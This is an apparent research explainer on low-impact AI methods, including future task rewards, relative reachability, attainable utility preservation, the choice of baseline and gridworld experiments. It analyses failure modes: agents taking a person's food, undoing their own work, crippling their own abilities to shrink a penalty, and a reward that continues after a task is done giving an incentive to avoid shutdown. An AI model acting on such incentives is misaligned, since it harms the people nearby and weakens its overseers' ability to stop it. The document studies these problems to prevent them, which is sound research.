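The default now earns more than holding. In general, the default earns γβ·F(1) and holding earns γ²β·F(1), so F(0), the chance that somebody will want the food, no longer affects which earns more.

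The filter removes the incentive to interfere, but the agent prefers leaving the person alone by only a small margin, γ(1−γ)β·F(1). This margin is 0.045 here and would be about 0.005 for a more patient agent with γ = 0.99.

### The same reward written as a penalty

The filter is closely related to relative reachability, the penalty that gave the 2018 paper its name. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

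R(x; y) = max over policies π of E[γᵣ^N_π(x; y)]

where N_π(x; y) is the number of steps that policy π needs to get from x to y. This is the attainability of a task whose goal is y, with the separate discount factor γᵣ. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline state:

d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states. Because of the max with 0, a state the agent has made easier to reach contributes zero, so it cannot offset one the agent has made harder to reach.

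An appendix to the 2018 paper gives an example with two vases and an agent whose only task is to do nothing. There are four states: both vases whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. If the agent breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach the state with both whole or the one with only the second broken. Both were reachable under the default, so the penalty is 2/4 when γᵣ is 1. When γᵣ is below 1, the penalty is (1 + γᵣ)/4, because the state with only the second vase broken was one step away under the default. The penalty for breaking both vases is 3/4 when γᵣ is 1.

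If the second vase would have broken by default, and the agent saves it but breaks the first, the penalty is 1/4, even though the number of whole vases is the same as in the default. Comparing only the totals would not detect that a different vase was broken. Krakovna and colleagues make the point about empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings. If only a fall in total empowerment were penalized, an agent could put a vase on the conveyor belt in place of the sushi and incur no penalty for breaking it.

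The link between the two rewards is the identity

min(a, b) = b − max(b − a, 0)

If a is the agent's attainability and b the reference agent's, the filtered reward is b minus the loss that relative reachability measures. With a uniform F and γᵣ equal to γ, averaging over tasks gives the average attainability from the baseline state, minus d_RR(s; s′). That average depends only on the default and the time, and the agent seems unable to influence either. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that the two methods create the same incentives in a deterministic world. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) also treat the future task approach as a variant of relative reachability.

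### Why no policy beats the default

Proposition 2 says that in a deterministic environment no policy π has a higher no-reward value than the baseline policy π′. Its proof is a chain of five expressions. Let s_T be the agent's state at time T and s′_T the reference agent's. The definitions give

W(π, s₀) = Σ_T γ^T · (1−γ)β · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ*(s_T, s′_T)

with D written as 1−γ at every step. Proposition 1 replaces the value by its formula, without an expectation, since nothing is random:

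= Σ_T γ^T · (1−γ)β · Σᵢ F(i) · γ^max(Nᵢ(s_T), Nᵢ(s′_T))

The longer of the two distances is at least as long as the reference agent's own. Putting the reference agent's distance in its place can therefore raise the power of γ but never lower it:

≤ Σ_T γ^T · (1−γ)β · Σᵢ F(i) · γ^Nᵢ(s′_T)

Two agents in the same state are equally far from every goal, so this equals

= Σ_T γ^T · (1−γ)β · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ*(s′_T, s′_T)

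An agent that follows the default in a deterministic world is always in the same state as the reference agent, so the last expression is exactly what the default earns:

= W(π′, s₀)

The result holds for any F, any β, any γ below 1, and any baseline policy, good or bad. Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of baseline to later work.

The inequality allows ties. A policy does as well as the default if it never leaves the agent further from any goal that F includes than the reference agent would be. If the tasks are like the four in the living room and none needs an empty plate, a robot with nothing to do is indifferent between standing still and taking the sandwich. Any small advantage from another source could then decide which it does.

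A more troubling limit is that W describes an agent without a task. Daniel Filan raised this objection to the definition of interference on AXRP, and the filter does not resolve it. Suppose there are two eggs in the fridge and a person will eat one for lunch, so one egg is left by default. The robot's task is to bake a cake, which takes an egg. If the person then has lunch, no egg is left, and the tasks that need one drop to 0. If the robot stops the person, one egg remains, as in the reference world, and those tasks count in full. If they make up a quarter of F, with an attainability of 0.90, the robot gains up to about 0.23β by keeping the person from lunch to make up for the egg it used. The paper does not discuss such a case, but it follows from the formula.

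### When the vase breaks by chance

In the earlier example, a person knocks over a vase one time in ten. The algorithm in the 2020 paper simulates the real world and the reference world with separate random draws, and a future task that needs the vase counts only if the vase survives in both. If the robot stands still, the vase survives in each world with probability 0.9, so it survives in both with probability 0.81. If the robot blocks the person, the vase is safe in the real world, so the probability that it survives in both rises to 0.9. Blocking the person therefore makes the task more likely to count, so the robot again has an incentive to interfere.

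The proof fails at its last line. An agent that follows the default is no longer certain to be in the same state as the reference agent, because the person may knock over the vase in one world but not in the other. If chance events turned out the same way in both worlds, the vase would be knocked over in both or in neither. The probability would then be 0.90 whether or not the robot blocked the person, so the robot would gain nothing by blocking.

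For a person who breaks the vase with probability p, blocking adds p to the chance that counts if there is no filter, and p(1−p) if there is a filter with separate draws:

| Chance that the person breaks the vase | Gain from blocking, no filter | Filter, separate draws | Filter, shared luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0 |
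| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With separate draws, the filter removes the incentive to interfere with a person who is sure to eat a sandwich, but it barely reduces the incentive to prevent rare accidents. The agent earns its own chance of keeping the option multiplied by the reference agent's chance, which it cannot change. The filter therefore only scales down each task's weight by the chance that the option would have survived by default.

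This can happen even when the robot is alone in the room. In the earlier example, the goal is ten steps away behind a door that permanently jams half of the time. The robot and the default agent it is compared with now both have to get through their own doors, so a robot that stands still gets a quarter of 0.90, or about 0.23. If it props its door open in advance, it gets half of 0.90, or 0.45.

Proposition 1 can also fail when outcomes are random. The formula assumes that both agents use the policy that is best for reaching the goal alone, and that policy may take risks that aren't worthwhile if the agent will have to wait anyway. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a shortcut takes one step but strands the agent one time in ten, while a safe route takes three steps. On its own, the agent prefers the shortcut (0.81 against 0.73). If the reference agent needs three steps, the safe route is better (0.73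 against 0.66). The formula gives 0.66, but the equation it is supposed to solve uses the best action and gives 0.73. The two agree whenever the world is deterministic, so Proposition 2 is unaffected.

### Can the two worlds share their luck?

Fixing the random seed, as Krakovna and colleagues suggest doing in the definition of interference, makes the world deterministic, so the five-line proof holds again. But they did not know how to fix the seed outside a simulator, and they list the stochastic case as a problem for future work.

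Keeping randomness the same across runs takes some care even in a simulator, because the seed has to cover everything that is random. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) ran a robot-control model three times from each seed in a deterministic simulator. The outcomes were inconsistent on 39% to 60% of the seeds, depending on the test, because the model chose its actions partly at random. When the experimenters seeded those choices too, three repeats agreed on all 100 seeds they tried.

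Outside a simulator, someone has to infer what would have happened otherwise from what did happen. For some systems this is easy. *Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (2026) studies systems in which the next state is a fixed linear function of the present state and the control, plus a disturbance. It evaluates other policies by rerunning them on the actual disturbances, which anyone who knows the linear function can recover by subtraction. But this only works if the disturbances would have been the same whatever the controller did. That is plausible for a gust of wind, but much less so for a person who can see the robot and react to it.

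One could also compare the probabilities of outcomes instead of the outcomes on a particular occasion. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) tests agents for side effects by using the whole distribution of outcomes that inaction might lead to as its baseline, which takes a lot of computation. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) proposed penalizing an agent for the difference between the probabilities of each state under its own actions and under the baseline, but they knew of no implementation at the time. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) learns something similar by subtracting a reference distribution of futures from the futures that follow a given action.

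Comparing probabilities would remove the incentive to block the person. Following the default leaves the probabilities unchanged, so its penalty is 0, while blocking raises the vase's chance of survival from 0.9 to 1 and is penalized. But harmful behavior can also have a penalty of 0. If only the vase counts, a robot could keep the person out and then break the vase itself one time in ten. The probabilities would match the default, yet in most of the cases where the robot broke the vase, the person would have left it intact.

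*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates the same problem with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Under both, 80% of patients recover, so recovery rates can't show that the second treatment kills 10% of patients who would have lived without it, while the first kills none.

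Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action within a single causal model, in which random background factors and the agent's action together determine the outcome. They infer those factors from what actually happened, then work out how the default would have turned out under the same ones. Harm is the amount by which the default would have been better, or 0 if it would have been worse. They prove that the default action has zero expected harm in every such model, which is very close to the guarantee that Proposition 2 lacks. Replacing the person's welfare with attainability in their definition would give a version of relative reachability in which no action could have a lower expected penalty than the default, even in a random world. They did not make this substitution, and their definition covers only single actions, with a sketch of how to extend it to sequences.

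But the method needs a causal model, and data on outcomes alone do not determine one. Richens and colleagues note that simulations are an exception because their noise is known. For other settings, they suggest using an upper limit on harm. For example, the chance that an action breaks a vase that would have survived by default is at most the smaller of two observable chances: that the vase survives by default, and that it breaks after the action.

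This can encourage interference in the vase example, even though it sounds cautious. Suppose the robot's task takes it across the room, nowhere near the vase. The person still breaks the vase one time in ten, so the limit is 0.1 even though the robot does no harm. If the robot also blocks the person on its way, the vase never breaks and the limit is 0. An agent designed to guarantee that it does no harm would therefore block the person. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) develops worst-case methods of this kind for sequences of actions. Its policies tend to stay on the observed path unless they can guarantee something better, and it would be worth checking them for the same problem.

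A causal model may also fail to carry any luck from one world to the other. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves, for a widely used type of model, that an observed outcome has no bearing on the other world if the two worlds have no possible next state in common. In the living room this happens as soon as the robot moves, because every state includes the robot's position. The random draws in the two worlds are then separate again, so a robot that crosses the room and leaves the person alone gets 0.81, and one that blocks the person on the way gets 0.90. To avoid this, the model would have to treat the person's behavior as a separate variable that doesn't depend on the robot's position.

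Newer work tries to learn such models from experience. *Look Back* (2026) trains agents on generated alternatives to what happened, without resetting a simulator or observing the random noise directly. It aims to make learning more efficient by separating the effects of an agent's actions from luck. The same technique might provide a reference agent that shares the actual agent's luck. Neither it nor the other methods described here has been applied to the future task reward, and there still seems to be no version of Proposition 2 that works outside a simulator.

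Shared luck would be of limited use in a chaotic environment, where tiny changes have large consequences. Lindner and colleagues point out that almost any action there makes the world very different from the baseline. A heavy penalty on that difference makes the agent do nothing, while a light one may let it do real damage. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger, which might alter the weather, delay a conception by seconds and so change who is born. They think a measure of impact should count only effects that somebody could predict.

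### Finishing before the option disappears

The first line of the proof also has a gap, unrelated to chance. It sets D to 1−γ at every step, although D is 1 in a terminal state. The figures below are a check on the formulas, not a published finding.

Suppose there is only one future task and it needs the sandwich. At times 0 and 1 the goal is one step away, for the real robot and the reference robot alike. From time 2 on the person has eaten the sandwich. The default is to stand still, but the robot can also end its episode at time 1. With γ at 0.9 and β at 1, the two policies earn:

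| | Time 0 | Time 1 | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 0 | 0.171 |
| Finishing at time 1 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.9 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.81 | – | 0.9 |

Finishing early earns more than five times as much as the default, so the agent has an interference incentive even though the world is fully deterministic and the filter is in place. The filter has no effect because the reference robot can still reach the sandwich at time 1. Ending the episode puts all the remaining weight in the agent's average attainability on the present moment, so the agent has a reason to finish while the default still leaves many options open.

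Such a robot lets the person eat but hurries to finish its current task, so that the next one can begin while there is still a sandwich to use. Hurrying may be harmless if the robot just delivers its box promptly. It is more likely to do harm if the quickest way to finish is to abandon the job, or if the next task involves taking the person's sandwich.

This case is also an exception to the claim that the filter and relative reachability create the same incentives. The filtered reward is the reference agent's attainability minus a penalty, and an agent that can decide when the episode ends can influence the first term. Keeping only the penalty would remove this difference. In a deterministic world, the default would then earn 0 at every step, including terminal steps, and no policy could earn more. Both policies in the table would earn 0.

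The penalty does not remove the incentive when outcomes depend on chance. If random events are drawn separately in the actual and reference worlds, a robot that stands still is penalized whenever its own vase breaks and the reference vase survives, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. It can avoid this expected penalty entirely by blocking the person.

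## Which default should the agent be compared with?

Proposition 2 holds for any baseline policy, so it does not help a designer choose one. It also assumes that the default begins when the agent does. In the living room example, the reference robot stood still from the start of the episode. A designer could instead compare the current room with the room as it was at the start, or with the room as it would be if the robot had skipped only its latest action.

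Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) pointed out in *Conservative Agency* that each comparison depends on an assumption about how the world already serves people's purposes.

| Comparison | Baseline state at time t | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s₀, the state at the start | People have already arranged things well |
| Initial | The state after t steps of the baseline policy from s₀ | Processes under way at the start will arrange things well |
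| Stepwise | The state after one step of the baseline policy from the agent's previous state | People and processes keep adjusting to what the agent does |

If the baseline is the starting state, the robot again has a reason to take the sandwich, and even the moving hands of a clock count as a change. Comparing with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start avoids this, but it can give the agent a reason to undo its own work.

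### The vase that goes back on the belt

The earlier example of offsetting, in which an agent lifts a vase off a conveyor belt and then puts it back, comes from the relative reachability paper by Krakovna and colleagues. After the agent is rewarded for rescuing the vase, it has nothing more to gain from it. In the reference world, nobody touched the vase and it broke, so the agent is penalized for the difference at every step while the rescued vase stays whole. It can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break.

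The strength of this incentive depends on which differences the measure counts. Relative reachability counts only lost options, and an agent with a whole vase has lost very little, since it can still break the vase later. If that takes four steps and γᵣ is 0.99, goals that involve a broken vase are about 4% less attainable than in the reference world. If γᵣ is 1, there is no loss, so this incentive to put the vase back disappears.

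Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method that Turner and colleagues proposed, counts gained options as well as lost ones, so keeping the vase would cost the agent much more under the initial comparison. AUP uses a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which need not have anything to do with the task. In their experiments, Turner and colleagues generated them at random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from Rᵢ if it takes action a in state s and then does as well as possible by Rᵢ alone. With ∅ standing for the action of doing nothing,

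Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent receives

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

R is the task reward and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Scale(s) is usually the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so the units of the auxiliary rewards don't affect the result. Suppose the four future tasks from the living room serve as auxiliary rewards, each with a value of 0.90. Breaking the vase changes the total by 0.90 out of 3.60, or a quarter. At a λ of 0.67, the default value in the paper's experiments, the penalty for breaking the vase is about 0.17, far more than the 0.017 the robot loses by walking around it.

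The comparison in this formula is stepwise, because Qᵢ(s, ∅) starts from the agent's current state. An agent that rescues the vase is penalized for the change only once, when it acts. From the next step on, the default is that the vase stays where the agent put it, so leaving it there adds no penalty.

### Damage that takes time

Comparing outcomes only one step ahead misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, the default already includes a broken vase.

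Inaction rollouts are meant to correct this. The agent uses a model of its environment to predict what would happen if it did nothing from now on. It makes one prediction from the state its action leads to and another from the state that doing nothing would have led to. The vase breaks in only one of these futures, so the agent pays the penalty when it lets go. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later time. Krakovna and colleagues instead give each state a value that takes in its whole rollout:

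RVₓ(s) = (1−γ) · [Vₓ(s) + γVₓ(I(s)) + γ²Vₓ(I(I(s))) + …]

Here Vₓ(s) is how well the agent could pursue goal x from state s, and I(s) is the state that one step of inaction leads to.

Rollouts also matter for interference. Suppose the robot can take the sandwich now and the person will finish it in 20 steps. AUP without rollouts gives the robot no reason to take the sandwich, but hardly discourages it from doing so in pursuit of another goal. This is because Qᵢ(s, ∅) is the value of waiting one step and then maximizing Rᵢ, which could include taking the sandwich after all. With γ at 0.99, the value is 0.90 if the robot takes the sandwich now and 0.89 if it waits one step. If the rollout continues until the person has finished, the comparison is 0.90 against 0. The planning agents in *Conservative Agency* ran their rollouts only to the ninth time step, which would be too short to cover the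 20 steps in this example.

Even with a perfect rollout, an agent may not prevent a delayed effect of its own action. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent must open the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts the broken vase, and the agent receives a penalty whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so walking away matches the default and adds no penalty. The agent will therefore leave the door open if closing it takes any effort.

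AI safety researchers discussed this problem online in 2020 and added a version with higher stakes. An agent accelerates a car towards its destination, and if it then does nothing, the car will run a red light and hit a pedestrian. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates. After that the collision is the default, so braking earns no credit and may bring a second penalty, because it changes what would otherwise happen.

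To see how the two comparisons differ, suppose an agent receives a penalty of one unit whenever a vase is whole in one world and broken in the other. Each episode lasts 20 steps, with no discounting. The vase on the belt breaks at step 5 by default. If the agent rescues it and puts it back, it breaks at step 8. The vase in the house breaks at step 5 if the door stays open.

| | Initial comparison | Stepwise comparison with rollouts |
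|---|---|---|
| Belt: keep the rescued vase | 16 | 1 |
| Belt: put it back | 3 | 2 |
| Door: leave it open | 16 | 1 |
| Door: close it | 0 | 2 |

The initial comparison favors the right behavior at the door and the wrong behavior at the belt, while the stepwise comparison does the reverse. (If only lost options counted, closing the door would cost no second unit, but it would still bring no saving.)

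The stepwise comparison can also penalize the robot for correcting its own mistake. Suppose the robot has picked up the person's plate by mistake. From the next step on, the default is that the robot keeps holding it. If the robot hands the plate back, the person eats the sandwich and an option disappears, so the robot receives a penalty. Under the initial comparison, handing it back brings the world closer to the default.

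### Should an agent undo its own effects?

In the relative reachability paper, Krakovna and colleagues recommended the stepwise comparison, but by 2020 they preferred the initial comparison. They argued that whether an agent should undo an effect depends on whether the effect is part of the task. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the store, so its effects on the house are not part of the task. Keeping the vase from breaking is the purpose of taking it off the belt. The stepwise comparison removes the incentive to undo either effect.

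They proposed using the initial comparison and letting the task reward protect the result. The agent would receive a reward of 1 in every state in which the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for lifting it. In the table's example, the agent loses one unit at each step from the fifth on by keeping the vase, so it will leave the vase off the belt if the continuing reward is larger than that loss. They argued that designers cannot list everything an agent should avoid, but can reasonably be expected to say what the task is meant to achieve.

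Lindner and colleagues objected that the states after a task is complete can contain side effects of their own, and that a reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to make the agent accept them. With a continuing reward of two and a half units per step in the example, the agent will break a lamp if that is the only way to save the vase, even though breaking it adds one unit per step to its penalty. They also noted that many tasks have no distinct end state and give reward at various times during an episode. And if reward keeps arriving after the task is done, the agent has a reason to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the field needed a new baseline that would prevent undesirable offsetting but allow the desirable kind.

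The worry about shutdown seems serious, though it applies to any reward that continues for as long as the agent runs. The problem of tasks without an end state is harder to avoid by writing the reward more carefully. A robot that sorts parcels all day receives a reward for each parcel, and its designers would instead have to describe a state of the whole warehouse that should be rewarded for as long as it lasts.

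The 2020 online discussion included a compromise that avoids continuing rewards. The agent uses the initial comparison, but the default restarts from the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward. After the rescue, the new default has the vase safely off the belt, so the agent would be penalized for putting it back. On the way to the store, no reward arrives until the end, so the agent still has a reason to close the door. The compromise therefore handles both examples correctly, but it depends on rewards being rare, because with a reward at every step it becomes the stepwise comparison. Designers would still need rollouts at each restart to catch effects that have been set in motion but haven't happened when the reward arrives.

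Naiff and Goel suggest a different compromise, in which the agent plans for a fixed number of steps and compares the result with doing nothing over the same period. This gives the agent a reason to close the door it has just opened, but not to reverse something it did years ago. They worry more about reversing old changes, because people may have made decisions that depend on those changes. For example, if a robot moved a fence last spring and the neighbors have since planted a hedge along it, moving the fence back would do new damage. This comparison still misses harm that appears after the period ends.

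All three comparisons share another weakness raised in the discussion. AUP measures what an agent could do, so the agent can lower its penalty by limiting its own abilities. Suppose one auxiliary reward is for pressing a red button, and the robot's route to its goal passes near that button. Its ability to press the button rises as it approaches and falls as it leaves, and AUP penalizes both changes. The robot never intended to turn towards the button, so if it could first block itself from doing so for a few steps, it could walk past with a smaller penalty.

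The initial comparison has another problem when the default is a disaster. In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri imagine an AI system that stops a hostile AI from wrecking the world. In the reference world, nobody stops the hostile AI, and nearly every future task becomes impossible. The future task reward uses the lower of the real and reference agents' attainabilities, so it falls to about 0 whatever the real agent does and no longer restrains that agent. Schimpf and Fluri present this as a hypothesis, without experiments, but it follows directly from the formula.

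Suppose a robot puts out a fire that would have burned a house down. Under the initial comparison, the house has burned down in the reference world, so the robot could smash all the furniture without losing any future task reward. A stepwise comparison would protect the furniture, because the house was still standing one step earlier. Schimpf and Fluri also expect prediction errors to be worse under the initial comparison, because the agent has to simulate the reference world from the start and grows more uncertain about it over time.

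### What does "doing nothing" mean?

In a grid world, doing nothing means staying put, and Krakovna and colleagues treat it as equivalent to turning the agent off for one step. Doing nothing is much less clearly defined for a driverless car. Lindner and colleagues point out that a car on a highway will probably crash if its controller does nothing. The stepwise comparison uses this default at every moment. The initial comparison has the same problem if the agent took over a car that was already moving.

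A default like this removes the protection that the penalty was supposed to give, though it doesn't give the agent an incentive to crash. Crashing carries no penalty because the car would also crash if the agent did nothing. AUP with rollouts does penalize steering around a bend, because steering keeps options open that inaction would have destroyed. The task reward then has to outweigh this penalty at every bend to keep the car on the road.

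In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) used a default in which nobody had ever successfully turned the AI on. The probabilities in that world make sense only if the AI has some chance of staying off, so they imagined sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas that would very occasionally block it. They also suggested hiding the AI in a sealed box, so that people outside could not tell whether it was running and only its decisions could make a difference. They acknowledged that people might still complicate the comparison by reacting to a failed start, most obviously by trying again.

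Comparing an agent with a version of itself that stands still can give a different result from comparing it with a world where it never existed. Suppose a robot is parked in the kitchen doorway, and a person can't get past it to eat lunch. If the default is standing still, the missed lunch is part of the default. If the default is a world without the robot, the robot has kept the person from their food and would have to move aside to match the default. The two defaults can also differ because people change their habits when they have a robot. A family may stop locking the back door because the robot usually does it. If the robot then stands still, the door stays unlocked, though the family would have locked it themselves if they had never owned a robot.

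Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, formalize this distinction by adding a separate set of transition probabilities for a world in which nobody has deployed the agent, alongside the usual ones for each of the agent's actions. They call an agent's performance detrimental if people can expect a worse result, by their own preferences, than they would get in that world. By this standard, stopping someone from drinking drain cleaner would normally count as a benefit, whereas the 2020 definition could count it as interference. But the standard depends on people's actual preferences, which designers of a general auxiliary reward hoped not to need.

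Removing the agent from the default doesn't solve the problem of chaotic environments, either. Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He votes for Alice partly because he ate apricots instead of biscuits, and she wins. The result matters a great deal, but Armstrong and Levinstein don't want it to count as high impact, since any number of small events could have swung an election that close.

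Their remedy is to describe the world by millions or billions of broad variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the largest difference the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values:

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

where V_w is the list of values in world w, X means that the start signal got through, and ¬X means that it did not. Because the AI cannot predict how breakfast will affect the election, the two probabilities stay close together.

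This works less well for an AI that predicts better. Lindner and colleagues argue that the more accurately an agent foresees the consequences of its actions, the more of them it is penalized for, and that chaotic effects can show up even in broad variables like the weather (air pressure in Dhaka seems a good example). They distinguish actions that an agent needs for almost any task, such as moving, from unusual ones, such as firing a weapon. A penalty that rules out firing a weapon does little harm, but a robot is useless if the penalty keeps it from moving. The stepwise comparison doesn't solve this problem, since its rollouts can diverge just as far after a single action.

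### Defaults chosen for safety

Researchers disagree about what a default is for. Lindner and colleagues say that the baseline should be a safe policy, one that harms neither the environment nor the agent. Krakovna and colleagues require only that it be what happens by default, whether or not that is safe. Standing still can meet both requirements for a robot in a living room, but for a car on the highway it can meet at most the second, because stopping there is dangerous.

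Recent work uses both approaches. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise comparison with inaction, because the agent is then penalized only once for each action and never for doing nothing. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt the AUP penalty to language-model agents. Their baseline can be the action that scores lowest on a measure of harm, the action that a set of evaluators disagree about least, or doing nothing.

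*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses inaction to decide whether an action has side effects, but also defines a "safe default" for each action. This default keeps the same intent while committing the agent to as little as possible in the outside world. If the agent is about to send an email, the safe default might be to save a draft. The operator has to fix these defaults in advance, so that nobody can see what an action will cost and then choose a default that makes it look better.

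A safe default makes much more sense for the car. If the default is to brake for anything in the road, braking for a pedestrian doesn't count as interference and isn't penalized. But the same is true of anything else designers build into the default, as with the robot whose evening round included covering the plants. A kitchen robot whose default is always the least harmful action might take away somebody's second slice of cake for the sake of their health, and it wouldn't be penalized either.

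A default that keeps the same intent creates a different problem. If the robot intends to save the sandwich for later tasks, its safe default would be a milder way of saving it, perhaps asking the person to wait. Comparing the robot's action with that default would show how forcefully it acted, but not that it shouldn't have interfered with the sandwich at all.

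## Have agents interfered in experiments?

Agents interfered in three small experiments, all from the first years of this work. Each took place in a gridworld, a simulated floor divided into squares. An object moved towards a person, and the agent, whose own goal was elsewhere, could stop it. Two experiments used the sushi belt and the third used a pallet in a factory.

### The dish on the belt

The first experiment is in the relative reachability paper by Krakovna and colleagues, published in 2018 and expanded in 2019. In this version of Sushi, the belt moves one square after each of the agent's actions, and the agent takes the dish off the belt by stepping into its square. Reaching the goal square earns a reward of 50 and ends the episode. Both routes to the goal are equally long, so the task favors neither.

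The agents learned by Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps updating its estimate of how much reward each action in each state will bring. They trained for 10,000 episodes, acting less and less randomly over the first 9,000 and without randomness over the last 1,000. Krakovna and colleagues combined three baselines (the starting state, the initial comparison and the stepwise comparison) with three measures of distance from the baseline: relative reachability, attainable utility (the measure behind AUP) and unreachability, which is how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. They averaged scores over 20 random seeds, with 1 for the best possible behavior and 0 for taking the dish.

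Agents with no penalty usually left the dish alone and scored 0.8. Agents penalized using relative reachability or attainable utility measured from the starting state took the dish off the belt, so they scored 0. With the initial or stepwise comparison, which both allow for what happens by default, agents scored close to 1 under every penalty. Discounting made little difference, and neither did counting gains in reachability as well as losses.

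The way Krakovna and colleagues chose β makes the zeros more convincing. For each penalty in each environment, they tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best score over the last 100 episodes. This score reflected the designers' true preferences, which the agents never observed. In effect, they were searching for a β at which the agent would behave well, and they found none for these two starting-state penalties. That fits the layout of the room, where the two routes are equally long, so even a tiny incentive is enough to determine which one the agent takes.

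The same procedure makes the successes less convincing, because a designer who already had a reliable score for good behavior would have little need for a general penalty.

### A pallet on its way to a person

Turner and colleagues ran a similar test for their 2019 paper. A pallet slides left across the floor towards a person and stops if the agent touches it. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal. If it stopped the pallet, Turner and colleagues subtracted 2 from its score, but they didn't show the agent this penalty. An agent that reached its goal therefore scored 1 if it left the pallet alone and −1 if it stopped it. They had in mind a factory robot that should not get in the way of the workers.

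Of the seven agents compared, only the AUP agent with the starting-state baseline blocked the pallet. A Q-learning agent with no penalty went past it, so the task itself did not cause the blocking.

This experiment isolates the cause better than Sushi does. The agent that interfered differed from the full AUP agent only in its baseline. Both planned with a perfect model of the environment and used the same learned values for 30 random auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues also changed other parts of AUP one at a time. An agent that used the initial comparison and one that counted only losses both left the pallet alone.

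The AUP planning agents had the same penalty weight, 0.67, in all five of the study's environments, so the researchers had not tuned it specifically for the one with the pallet. The relative reachability agent had a weight of 0.2, to match earlier results. The two research groups had also written their code separately, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the interference.

### When interfering takes longer

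In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues used the version of Sushi in which removing the dish takes the longer path. They compared agents with no auxiliary reward, with a reversibility reward, and with the future task reward, with and without the baseline filter.

Some agents computed attainability exactly. Others estimated it with a small neural network that takes a state and a goal as input. The network was used to scale up, because the exact method ran out of memory in the study's largest environment. The exact agents used a discount factor of 0.99 and 10 random seeds, and the network agents used 0.95 and 50 seeds. All agents trained in Sushi for 50,000 episodes. The results are averages over the last 1,000 episodes, when the agents no longer explored at random.

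Krakovna and colleagues had supplied a perfect model of the default in their earlier study. In this one, the agents learned from experience what doing nothing leads to, and assumed that nothing would change in states where they had not yet tried it. An exact model gave similar results.

They also chose β differently, taking the highest value at which the agent still did its task. Exact agents had to earn the full task reward and network agents at least 90% of it. This rule needs no hidden score for good behavior, so a designer could use it outside a test. But because it yields a high β, the experiment can't show the weakest auxiliary reward that would still make the agent take the longer path.

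The table gives the average number of interferences per episode in Sushi and of side effects per episode in the other rooms:

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Two boxes, two coins | Three boxes, three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no filter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, exact, with filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
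| Future tasks, network, no filter | 0.64 ± 0.07 | 0.12 ± 0.05 | 0.22 ± 0.06 | 0.53 ± 0.09 | 1.04 ± 0.12 |
| Future tasks, network, with filter | 0.05 ± 0.01 | 0.12 ± 0.05 | 0.22 ± 0.06 | 0.53 ± 0.09 | 1.04 ± 0.12 |

The exact agents took the longer path and removed the dish in every episode without the filter and in none with it. These two results mostly confirm a calculation, because every exact agent ended up with the policy that value iteration directly computes as the best one for the same reward.

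The network agents are better evidence of what happens when an agent has only rough estimates of its future options. They interfered less than the exact agents when there was no filter, though their lower discount factor may explain part of the difference. If the ± figures are standard errors, 0.64 ± 0.07 is what we would expect if 32 of the 50 agents always took the dish and the other 18 never did.

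The filter reduced the average to 0.05. At least one of the 50 agents must have taken the dish in some episodes and left it in others, because if two agents always interfered and the rest never did, the average would be 0.04, and with three it would be 0.06. Proposition 2 doesn't rule this out, since it applies to the exact reward and not to a network's estimate of it.

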